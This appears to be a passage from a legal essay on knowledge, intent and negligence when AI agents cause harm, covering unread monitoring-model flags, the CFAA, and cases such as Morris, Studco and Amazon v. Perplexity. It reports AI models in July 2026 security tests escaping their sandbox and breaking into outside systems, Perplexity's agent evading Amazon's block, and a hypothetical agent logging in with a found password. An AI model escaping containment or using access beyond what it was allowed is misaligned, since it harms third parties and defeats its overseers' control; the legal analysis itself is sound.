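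But suppose that 40 of the monthly profiles report an insolvency and that 24 of those are wrong. The other 9,960 profiles contain 26 errors, so the overall rate is still 50 in 10,000. An insolvency notice has a 60% chance of being false, compared with about 0.26% for any other profile. The head of publishing learns this from a weekly report that lists every notice contradicted by the official register. After reading three of these reports, she has the report switched off but leaves the agent running, and the trader's profile is published the following week.

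The case against her is now much stronger. She believed that any given insolvency notice was more likely false than true, and she got rid of the document she could have used to identify the false ones. Her lawyer would argue that 60% is not a "high" probability. Courts have not fixed a number, and a jury could reasonably decide either way at 60%, though hardly at 95%.

Her reason for switching off the report matters too. If she did so because the register had changed its format and the list had become useless, she was not avoiding anything. An email saying she would rather not have these lists on file would be very damaging.

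A firm that never built such a report would, awkwardly, be in a better legal position than one that built it and switched it off, at least where the law requires knowledge. The first firm has no belief about its insolvency notices and has taken no step to avoid forming one, so a claimant or prosecutor would have to rely on rules about carelessness, including how much an operator should monitor.

### Certain of some harm, but not of which

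The 60% figure helps a prosecutor because it applies to each notice. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons examined the harder situation in which each act carries a low risk but there are so many acts that some harm is practically certain. A company that builds enough tall buildings knows some workers will die. Courts do not treat it like a driver who sees a man in the road and keeps going, and it is not even negligent if its precautions were reasonable. Simons defends this difference, but as Helmreich and Pritchard read him, he also shows that it is hard to justify ethically.

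One argument for the law's position is that knowledge should not depend on a firm's size. If the profile firm were split into 100 firms that each published 100 pages a month with the same software, each would average half a false page a month and have about a 61% chance of publishing none (0.995¹⁰⁰). None could be nearly certain of publishing an error. If near-certainty of some error counted as knowledge of each error, merging the 100 firms would turn innocent publishers into knowing ones, even though every page and precaution stayed the same. Large hospitals, railways and newspapers would also count as knowing of every harm they caused, merely because of their size.

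The objection is that the company's attitude can't be inferred from low odds of harm. In another version of Helmreich and Pritchard's example of the bus company with unreliable brakes, the company, Breakout, also owns a safer car service and has worked out that occasional bus accidents send customers there. It therefore keeps the buses running and hopes for accidents. Breakout intends the harm, even though its passengers face no more risk than those of a company that regrets every crash.

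Most companies are not like Breakout, so Helmreich and Pritchard also look at what separates a careful risk-taker from an indifferent one. A lorry driver who plans to drive for decades can be sure of hurting someone eventually, but on any given day he reasonably expects not to, and he brakes if a pedestrian steps out. Helmreich and Pritchard consider the objection that a large company cannot react in this way, because its managers set policies and are not there to step in when something goes wrong.

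An AI agent that publishes without review has the same problem, since nobody is there to stop the one bad page, but software can stop some bad pages. If the profile firm could easily hold back every notice that contradicts the register and doesn't bother, it is much less like the lorry driver.

For crimes that require knowledge, the argument from scale seems the better one. The objections show that a firm may be careless or callous, but the law has separate terms for those faults. Even so, the statistical defence fits the insolvency notices poorly, because they put a large risk on 40 identifiable businesses a month. Simons himself regards a risk concentrated on a few people as worse than the same risk spread thinly.

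### What the defendant actually believed

All of this assumes that a court will look for the defendant's real beliefs. In 2023 the US Supreme Court confirmed that courts must do so under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. The Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge.

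In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu*, whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of overcharging government health programmes. The chains had to report their "usual and customary" prices. They sold many drugs to cash customers at a discount but reported the higher list prices. The chains argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it their way. The whistleblowers had evidence that the chains understood the phrase to cover discounted prices and tried to hide the discounts, but the lower court accepted the chains' defence and treated their actual beliefs as irrelevant.

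The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. It held that the chains' knowledge depended on what they thought when they submitted the claims, and that a reasonable interpretation their lawyers found afterwards was no defense. The Court also described deliberate ignorance under the Act as being aware of a "substantial risk" that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to check. A substantial risk is easier to prove than the "high probability" in *Global-Tech*, so "deliberate ignorance" can mean different things under different statutes.

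A Mondaq article on AI agents and criminal law describes a case where this would matter. A struggling hospital has an agent assign billing codes and invoice the federal government, with instructions to maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent starts choosing codes that inflate the bills. The article concludes that no human acted "knowingly" or "willfully", as health care fraud requires, and that the staff were at worst negligent.

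That is probably right if nobody suspected anything. But if the finance director saw income per patient jump, could think of no medical reason for it and decided not to open the coding files, she would look deliberately ignorant under the civil False Claims Act. If she honestly believed that the agent was correcting years of underbilling, her defense is stronger under *SuperValu*, even if a more careful director would have checked. The Court did not decide whether failing to notice a glaring risk can ever count as reckless disregard.

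### Logs, warnings and flags that nobody reads

The finance director saw a total, but many systems record warning signs in files that no one opens. There is little legal authority on whether the owner of such a file knows what is in it. The closest decision is *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), from the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit.

In 2018 fraudsters posing as a steel supplier emailed Studco, a metal fabricator, to say that the supplier had changed banks. Studco sent four payments totalling more than $550,000 to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. The payment orders named the supplier, but the account belonged to a woman whom the fraudsters had also duped. The credit union's software generated a warning whenever the name on a payment order didn't match the name on the account. According to *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes,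 Requires Actual Knowledge* (Hardy, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), the software generated hundreds to thousands of these warnings a day without notifying anyone, and no employee ever read one.

The trial judge held the credit union liable because due diligence would have revealed the mismatch. The appeal court reversed. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial transactions that Virginia has adopted, a bank may rely on the account number unless it knows that the name and number refer to different people. The court held that a bank knows this only if an individual employee actually knows it at the time of the deposit. It also refused to establish that knowledge by combining facts held by different employees, which the court in the *Bank of New England* case had done.

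Judge Wynn agreed with that reading of the statute but saw the evidence differently. Before the last two payments arrived, one employee had looked into money leaving the account, and Wynn thought a court could infer that the employee had learned of the mismatch. On that view, those enquiries could establish knowledge, even though thousands of unread warnings could not.

The ruling helps other operators less than it appears to, because the statute expressly exempts banks from comparing the name with the number, and the profile firm has no such exemption. The warnings in *Studco* were also weak evidence. In *Brief in Opposition*, the credit union's lawyers, Bredehoft and Pratt (2025), told the Supreme Court that the software issued a warning even when one record had "John X" and the other "X, John", and only after the credit union had accepted the deposit.

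In *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, Studco's lawyers, Eldridge, Patel and Jaworski (2025), relied on another section of the Code, 1-202(f). It treats an organisation as knowing what would have reached the responsible person if the organisation had used due diligence, which means keeping up reasonable routines for passing on significant information. In 2019 a different federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, asked whether Wells Fargo should be deemed to know of a mismatch because it had not passed on information from its automated audit trail. The decision is not binding precedent, and Wells Fargo won easily because the Code lets banks ignore names. But an operator without that protection could lose on the same question.

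Bredehoft and Pratt answered that section 1-202(f) covers only information that an individual in the organisation already has and has not yet passed on. On their reading, a warning that exists only in software never becomes the organisation's knowledge, however bad the organisation's routines are, whereas it can on Eldridge and colleagues' reading.

No court appears to have ruled on whether a flag from a *monitoring model*, a second AI model that checks an agent's output, counts as knowledge. The best argument that it does is that such models do work employees used to do. If a clerk at the profile firm had noticed that the trader's page contradicted the register, a court could often have treated her knowledge as the firm's. It seems wrong that the firm should be treated as knowing less because it replaced her with software. As the title of the law firm Katten's *The More You Know Can Hurt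 You* suggests, *Studco* gives banks an incentive to avoid knowing. Any operator deciding whether anyone should read the flags would have the same incentive.

On the other side, knowledge ordinarily means that a person is aware of something, and here nobody was aware of the false pages. Counting every flag as knowledge might also lead firms to stop monitoring, as legislators have already worried about websites that voluntarily screen users' posts. Flags can also be wrong. Suppose the firm's monitoring model catches 80% of the 50 false pages each month and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,950 accurate ones. It flags 40 false pages and 199 accurate ones, so a flagged page has only a one-in-six chance of being false. Even an employee who read the flag would have little more than a reason to check the page. If the model wrongly flagged only 0.1% of accurate pages, about 10 a month, a flagged page would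 have an 80% chance of being false.

With a model that accurate, a claimant may not need to argue that the flag itself is knowledge. If the head of publishing knows that four out of five flagged pages are false and sends the flags to a folder that nobody opens, the claimant can rely on that decision, because the head of publishing believes each page in the folder is probably false and has arranged not to learn which pages they are. Her lawyer would reply that she had no belief about the trader in particular, since any page picked at random was still 99.5% likely to be right. That reply is weak if she was entitled to read the flags, but an English court that required a suspicion "targeted on specific facts" might accept it.

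## Criminal liability for what a program does on its own

A prosecutor can use deliberate ignorance only when someone suspected the truth. Programs also do harm that their owners never suspected. The best-known American case about such a program is *United States v. Morris* (1991), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states.

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. He wanted to show how poor security was on the networks that then made up the internet. The worm got in by exploiting flaws in common programs, using connections that let users of one computer into another without a password, and guessing passwords.

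Morris wanted the worm to spread widely and stay hidden while using little computing time, and he did not intend it to crash computers. He programmed it to check whether a computer already had a copy and normally move on if it did. But other programmers could have kept the worm out by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had it install another one every seventh time it received that report. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. Machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

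The statute at the time punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes damage. Morris argued that "intentionally" covered the damage too. The court disagreed, mainly because of how Congress had changed the wording. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but the 1986 version put "intentionally" only before the access. Some passages in the committee reports favoured Morris because they described the offence as malicious damage. Others showed that Congress had raised the standard to protect people who accidentally accessed someone else's files, a concern that relates only to access. The court upheld his conviction and his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

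Under the *Model Penal Code*'s default rule, one mental state would probably have applied to both elements, but Congress has never adopted the Code. In 1996, another federal appeals court followed *Morris* in the case of a former bank employee who had logged in with her old password.

*Morris* is a weaker precedent for prosecuting the owners of AI agents than it first appears. The court held Morris liable for damage he neither wanted nor expected, but he did intend his worm to enter computers on which he had no account. The owner of an AI agent may not have wanted or expected the break-in itself.

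### The hacking statute today

Congress has since rewritten the offence Morris committed. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, now protects almost every computer connected to the internet. Section 1030(a) contains these offences:

| Subsection | Conduct | Mental state for access | Mental state for damage or other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Obtaining national security secrets, then passing them on or keeping them | Knowledge | Wilfully passing on or keeping the secrets, with reason to believe they could harm the US |
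| (a)(2) | Obtaining information | Intent | None; damage is not an element |
| (a)(3) | Entering a non-public federal government computer | Intent | None; damage is not an element |
| (a)(4) | Using access to commit fraud | Knowledge | Intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending harmful code or commands | Access is not an element, but the sending must be knowing | Intent to cause damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Damage after unauthorised access | Intent | Recklessness |
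| (a)(5)(C) | Damage and loss after unauthorised access | Intent | None |
| (a)(6) | Trafficking in passwords | Access is not an element, but the trafficking must be knowing | Intent to defraud |
| (a)(7) | Extortion through threats to computers or data | Access is not an element | Intent to extort |

Subsection (a)(5)(C) keeps the rule from *Morris*, but a first offence carries at most a year in prison. If the harm is serious enough, a first offence can carry up to five years for reckless damage and up to ten for intentional damage. "Damage" means harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so an agent that only copies files may cause none, although copying is enough for (a)(2).

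Every offence in the table requires a person to have known or intended something. Recklessness appears once and applies only to the damage.

Kerr, a specialist in computer crime, writes in a law review article that most laws against unauthorised access require the defendant to know that the access is unauthorised. He found that almost all disputes over the mental element had arisen under statutes that required damage, and that the defendants in those disputes admitted knowing they had no right to be in the computer. Courts therefore have little guidance on a defendant who says he never meant to enter the computer at all.

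England's hacking offence, in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, also requires intent to secure access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. But the intent need not concern any particular computer, so someone who sends an agent to break into whatever it can find is guilty even without knowing which computers it found. Section 202a of the German Criminal Code covers getting past security measures to reach someone else's data. *Eventualvorsatz* is enough, so a prosecutor could argue that a company saw a break-in as possible and accepted it. That state of mind would not satisfy the American statute.

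### The July 2026 intrusions

Disclosures by two AI developers in July 2026 gave this question some urgency. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, summarises them.

In early July OpenAI began testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. It ran them in an isolated test environment whose only outside connection passed through another company's software. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that software and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and counted about 17,000 actions in under two days, or roughly one every ten seconds, which is too fast for anyone to approve each one. OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders several days later.

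OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own security tests. It found that several of its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some of the test environments connected.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor could use subsection (a)(5)(B), which covers reckless damage. The prosecutor would argue that OpenAI took a highly capable model, told it to exploit software flaws, deliberately reduced its safeguards and left it with a restricted route to the internet. A jury might well call that reckless. The case against Anthropic is weaker, because staff who believe a system is offline are not consciously risking that it will attack someone online. They may still have been careless in not checking.

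The problem with the theory is that subsection (a)(5)(B) requires intentional access as well as reckless damage. OpenAI's staff may have been reckless about whether the models would get out, but even overwhelming evidence of that would not prove that they intended the access. The prosecutor would also need evidence that the models impaired something at Hugging Face and did not merely look around.

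A month after the intrusions, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided a dispute about an AI shopping assistant, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Judge Milan Smith (2026) pointed out that the Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that "whoever" means a person or a company. He wrote that the assistant was a tool, however advanced it was. On that reading, a court could treat a model's break-in as the act of the company using it, and in the July tests the developers were using their own models. But a tool has no intent, so the missing intent would have to come from somebody at the company.

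Cohen and colleagues rely on *Morris* and on a 2021 ruling about Porsche. The Porsche court accepted, at an early stage of the case, that a car owner had adequately alleged intent, even though the company did not want the damage its remote software update caused. But Porsche meant to reach the cars it updated, and Morris meant to reach the computers his worm entered, whereas nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant the models to reach Hugging Face.

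A prosecutor might instead borrow the old rule that someone who shoots at one person and hits another is as guilty as if he had hit his target. OpenAI's staff presumably wanted the models to break into something. But they wanted this inside the sandbox, where the company was free to attack its own targets, so they had no guilty intention that a court could transfer to Hugging Face.

The legal position would change if someone at a developer saw that a model had escaped and let the test continue, because that person would then know where the model was and what it was likely to do next. Developers will also find it harder to call the next escape unforeseeable. That should make recklessness easier to prove, which would matter a good deal if Congress ever extended the recklessness standard to access.

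### The executive order and what followed

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about a month before the intrusions. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the Act against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully and then use it for a crime.

Cohen and colleagues write that companies may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. That seems overstated. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first, but only Congress can change the elements of a federal crime. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's advisory, likewise says that the order does not expand the Act. The order makes an investigation more likely but does not change the "intentionally accesses" element.

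As of 30 July 2026, Alston & Bird knew of no case on criminal liability under the Act for autonomous hacking by an AI agent. The response in Congress has focused more on control than on blame. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled an "AI Kill Switch Act". According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous. The companies would also have to report incidents and build the means to suspend their systems, but these measures would not make intent easier to prove.

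The victims could sue under section 1030(g), which allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation to seek compensation. Cohen and colleagues think recklessness or foreseeability might support such a claim. But the claimant has to prove a violation, including intentional access where the offence requires it, and the same subsection rules out claims for negligent design of software. An ordinary negligence claim outside the Act would avoid both problems.

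### When an ordinary operator's agent breaks in

Few operators run hacking tests, but any agent that can browse the web may reach a page it isn't allowed to open. Suppose a firm uses an agent to write business profiles, and the agent needs information from a credit database that requires a login. It finds a customer's password on another website, logs in and copies the records. The firm has no account with the database and no permission to use it. The firm could be in any of the three situations that Alston & Bird's advisory describes.

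In the first case, the head of publishing told the agent to get into the database without paying. She intended the access, and it makes no difference to her liability that software typed the password.

In the second, she told the agent to complete every profile "whatever it takes". Alston & Bird thinks a court might ask whether, given what she knew of the agent's abilities, the break-in was foreseeable enough to count as knowing participation. Foreseeability is a strange test for an offence of intent. The Second Circuit recounted in *Morris* that the Senate committee behind the 1986 wording wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access and to catch people with a clear intent to enter. An instruction like hers may be careless without showing that intent. The instruction would be much better evidence against her if she had already seen the agent use stolen passwords and then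 repeated it.

In the third, she told the agent to use only public sources, and it used the password anyway. Alston & Bird considers this the hardest case for a prosecutor. Prosecution becomes easier if the firm had ignored earlier warnings, switched off safety controls or knowingly given the agent more access than it needed.

To convict a model's developer of helping a customer's crime, a prosecutor must show that the developer wanted the crime to succeed. Just Security compares two prosecutions to show how much this requires. Staff at Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, rewrote the advertisements to disguise what they offered and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Juries convicted three of its officers, and two others pleaded guilty. FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated government warnings, but it gave them the same service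 as everyone else, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A developer that sells one general-purpose model to millions of customers looks more like FedEx, but it would look like Backpage if it adapted the model to help known criminals avoid detection.

### Intent in the design of a program

Some programs carry out criminal acts so fast that no person could intend each one separately. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether a trader was guilty of *spoofing*, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it.

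Michael Coscia traded commodity futures with software he had hired a programmer to write. To buy at a low price, the software placed a small genuine order to buy and several large orders to sell. The large orders made it look as though many sellers had arrived, so the price fell and the small order was filled. The software then cancelled the large orders and reversed the process to sell at a higher price. Each cycle took less than a second. Coscia made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks.

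Coscia said that his large orders were real because anyone quick enough could have accepted them, and that many honest traders cancel most of their orders. But the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would avoid being filled. The software cancelled them after a fraction of a second, as soon as anyone accepted part of one, or once the small order had gone through. On one exchange, other traders filled about 36% of his small orders and only 0.08% of his large ones. An honest trader may cancel an order because something changes after he places it, but Coscia used his software to place large orders that he already meant to cancel. The court upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence.

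The prosecutor did not have to show that Coscia knew about any particular order, because Coscia had decided the purpose of all the large orders when he chose the rule that produced them.

Intent is harder to prove this way with a trained model, because nobody wrote a rule for when to break in. A court can still look at the operator's instructions, the tools the agent could use and the limits the operator set. This evidence may help the defence. For example, OpenAI built a sandbox for its test, and Anthropic told its models that they were offline. Those choices may have been inadequate, but they are what one would expect from people who did not want a break-in. An operator who gave an agent a list of stolen passwords could not make the same argument.

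### When nobody wanted the crime

Criminal law has long dealt with people who commit crimes through others. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, and told her it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, and the boy was an *innocent agent*, someone who carries out another person's crime without being guilty of it. A US federal statute similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

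Innocent agency attributes an act to someone who already has a guilty mind. The mother wanted her baby dead, so she was guilty even though the poison reached the baby by a route she had never planned. An operator who orders a break-in would likewise be guilty even if the AI agent found its own way in. But no one has been shown to have had a guilty mind in the July intrusions, and innocent agency cannot supply one.

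In 2010, the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy proposed models of criminal liability for offences by AI systems. One model borrows from the law on accomplices. Some American states hold a person who joins in one crime responsible for a further crime that was its natural and probable consequence. If two men plan a robbery and one shoots the cashier, the other may be guilty of the shooting even though he never wanted it. Hallevy would apply this rule to programmers and users who ought to have foreseen that an AI system would commit an offence.

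He argues that a programmer or user who was merely careless is guilty only where the law punishes negligence. If they set out to commit one crime with the system and it committed another, he considers them guilty of the second crime as though they had intended it.

Neither half of Hallevy's model helps much here. The hacking statute has no negligence offence, so the careless developer is not liable under this model either. The other half requires an original crime, and testing one's own model isn't a crime. Accomplice liability also normally requires a principal offender who has committed the crime, and a program with no legal personality cannot commit one. Hallevy answered this objection by arguing that an AI system could itself be criminally liable, but no court has accepted that.

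The borrowed doctrine has also lost support. The *Model Penal Code* omits it, and in *R v Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court abandoned a similar rule for people who join in a crime. In England, a jury may now infer intent from a person's foresight that a companion might go further, but foresight is no longer a substitute for intent. It would be odd to revive the doctrine for software while courts are abandoning it in human cases.

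The situation is different when the people behind a program accept in advance that it may break the law, as in one Swiss art project. In 2014 the artists' group !Mediengruppe Bitnik wrote the *Random Darknet Shopper*, a program with a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoin that bought random items from an online black market and had them posted to a gallery in St. Gallen. Its purchases included ten ecstasy pills.

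The artists had chosen the shop but not the pills. If just a quarter of the goods on offer had been drugs, twelve random purchases would have included at least one about 97% of the time (1 − 0.75¹²). Swiss law, like German law, treats accepting such a possibility as intent. One of the artists said publicly that they were responsible for whatever the bot did, because they had run the code.

The prosecutor seized the exhibits in January 2015, then returned everything except the pills and brought no charges. He reasoned that the public interest in the questions the work raised justified displaying the drugs, and did not rely on the program's randomness. A company that sends an agent to shop on a black market for commercial reasons should not expect the same leniency. If a company's agent was buying office supplies and ended up with ecstasy, however, the company could credibly argue that it never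 accepted that outcome.

### Shopping after the site has objected

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity raises almost the opposite problem from the July intrusions. Perplexity knew Amazon objected to its shopping agent, but the question was whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop for a user who is logged in to Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that evaded it.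 Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts until the case was over. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held in that case that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own.

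The same court lifted the order against Perplexity on 4 August. Smith explained that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers, so the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, which on these facts did not amount to entering Amazon's computers. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and focused on whether it had permission.

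Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. He reasoned that if Perplexity were hacking Amazon, customers who asked it to buy things might be guilty of helping, and he thought it unlikely that Congress wanted that. He confined the ruling to the evidence before the court and the meaning of "access", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, including tort.

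The ruling is cautious, but it makes a lot depend on where the software runs. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that many agents now run on their provider's servers. If an agent does the same shopping from a data centre, its access might count as the provider's, and then *Power Ventures* would be a serious problem. Wu would ask on whose behalf the agent is acting. A provider carrying out a user's request would be presumed to share the user's right to enter the site, until the site showed that the provider was using the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product.

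That is a more sensible dividing line than the location of a server, but it has a limit that matters for unwanted intrusions. To find the intent behind an agent's access, Wu would look to the user who gave it the task. This works well enough when a user asks an agent to buy a kettle. But if the agent breaks into a site that the user had no right to enter, she has no permission to pass on to the agent, and it would be unfair to infer from her request for a kettle that she intended the break-in.

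The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Amazon's objection makes the *user's* access unauthorised. Wu thinks it does not. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described authorisation as a gate that is either up or down, and a customer with a valid password can pass through the gate whatever software she uses. But the Court did not decide which kinds of restriction count as gates, so a website operator could argue that a technical block on AI agents is one.

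Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported, so the August ruling stands.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If Amazon can prove that, the question of access may reopen, because Smith did not rule out that Perplexity controls the assistant closely enough to be entering Amazon's servers itself.

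Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Muse users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon would not normally have to prove anyone's knowledge or intent to win a claim for breach of those conditions, but it would have to show that Meta itself had agreed to them. If Amazon instead argued that Meta had induced customers to break their agreement, it would have to prove knowledge and intent.

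## Negligence and the duty to check

Someone suing OpenAI for negligence would not need to show that anyone there meant its models to enter Hugging Face's computers, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove. The court would ask what a reasonable developer should have done. An honest belief that the sandbox was secure would be no defence if a reasonable developer would have tested it. The court would consider both what OpenAI actually knew and what it should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge.

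American state courts generally split a negligence claim into five parts. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it. The breach must have caused the harm in fact, and the connection must be close enough for the law to recognise, a requirement American lawyers call *proximate cause*. The claimant must also have suffered an injury. English courts use much the same parts under slightly different names.

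### Who owes a duty to whom

Abungu (2026) points out in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that American courts consider foreseeability separately for duty, breach and proximate cause. A judge decides whether there was a duty, while a jury usually decides the other two. States differ a good deal on how foreseeability affects duty. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin don't consider it at that stage, while courts in New York look closely at the facts of each case.

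Abungu imagines a hospital whose AI agent schedules operations and puts a heart patient too far down the list, and the patient dies. Under New York's approach, the agent's developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this scheduling error, and could win before a jury heard the case. Abungu proposes that judges treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) as foreseeable when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care. The developer could still argue before the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

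Abungu's proposal would not help the trader whom the profile firm wrongly called insolvent, because it is limited to personal injury and the trader lost only money. English and American courts are reluctant to impose a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, partly because one mistake can cost an unlimited number of people money. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to economic and emotional harm where a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. Mixing up two companies with similar names is a clerical error, so the trader's claim would probably fail that test too.

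German law is more favorable to the trader. Section 824 of the Civil Code makes a person liable for a false factual statement that endangers someone's credit if they knew or should have known it was false. In England and the United States, the trader would normally sue for defamation instead. Private claimants in American defamation cases usually have to prove negligence too, so he would still need to show what the firm should have checked.

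### The kind of harm and the path to it

Operators of AI agents will often say that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Some legal scholars consider this a serious difficulty, because they doubt that a reasonable person could foresee a system's behaviour if the people who built it cannot.

Courts have usually asked for less foresight than that. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy of eight knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it was enough that a child could foreseeably burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion. The Court of Appeal was stricter a year later in *Doughty v Turner*. A factory worker had knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and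 burned a man standing nearby. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the court treated an eruption as a different kind of accident, so the injured man lost.

The two cases are hard to reconcile, because both men's lawyers could describe the injury as a burn from something hot. American decisions vary in the same way. According to Abungu, most states do not require the exact injury to be foreseeable to establish breach. A drunk driver who hits a mailbox is as negligent as an equally drunk driver who kills two teenagers. But to establish proximate cause, the injury must be of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, and a claim may fail if the harm resulted from an unexpected chain of events.

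The kind of harm the profile firm could foresee is someone losing credit because of a false statement about their solvency. In the trader's case, the harm arose from a confusion between two similar names. Suppose instead that the agent had emailed the trader's bank to ask whether he was bankrupt, and the bank had frozen his account in response. Nobody at the firm expected the agent to send emails, but the harm would still be lost credit from a false suggestion of insolvency. If the agent had broken into the insolvency register and corrupted its records, the harm would be of a different kind, and the firm would have a better argument.

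Liability therefore depends heavily on how broadly the court describes the kind of harm. "Any damage an AI agent might do" would cover everything, so foreseeability would no longer limit liability. Nearly every operator would escape liability if the harm were described as "confusing these two companies because of an outdated address file". A sensible description is specific enough that a reasonable operator would know what to guard against. "False claims of insolvency" meets that standard because the operator would know to check the register.

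Abungu also argues that developers who rely on unpredictability chose it, because they could have used simpler, more transparent methods such as decision trees but preferred systems that are more accurate and harder to explain. This argument is weak for many tasks, such as writing a business profile, that a decision tree cannot do, because the developer's only alternative was to build nothing. The argument works better against operators. The profile firm did not have to let its agent publish without review, and it could have changed that setting in an afternoon.

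### What a check costs and what it saves

Whether the firm breached its duty depends largely on the precautions it failed to take. The best-known American test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge with nobody on board broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he would have noticed the leak, and pumps on nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat.

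Under Judge Learned Hand's test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Hand held that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours in daylight, but he did not say that person could never leave.

Suppose the profile firm would have to pay €2 per page for someone to read its 10,000 monthly pages. Suppose also that 5 of the 50 false pages each cause €5,000 of harm, while the other 45 go unnoticed or contain only trivial errors.

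| | Pages read | Monthly cost | Harm at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 10,000 | €20,000 | €25,000 |
| Read only pages alleging insolvency or crime | 400 | €800 | Depends on how many harmful pages are among the 400 |

Reading everything is worth the money only if it prevents more than 80% of the harm (20,000 ÷ 25,000), which means stopping, on average, more than four of the five harmful pages. Tired people reading hundreds of similar pages a day may well fall short of that.

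Suppose that four of the five harmful pages are among the 400, as one would expect of pages that accuse people of insolvency or crime, and that readers catch three of them. Reading the 400 would then prevent €15,000 of harm for €800. Reading the other 9,600 pages would cost another €19,200 and could prevent at most €5,000. Under Hand's test, the firm is negligent if it leaves the 400 unread, but it need not read the rest.

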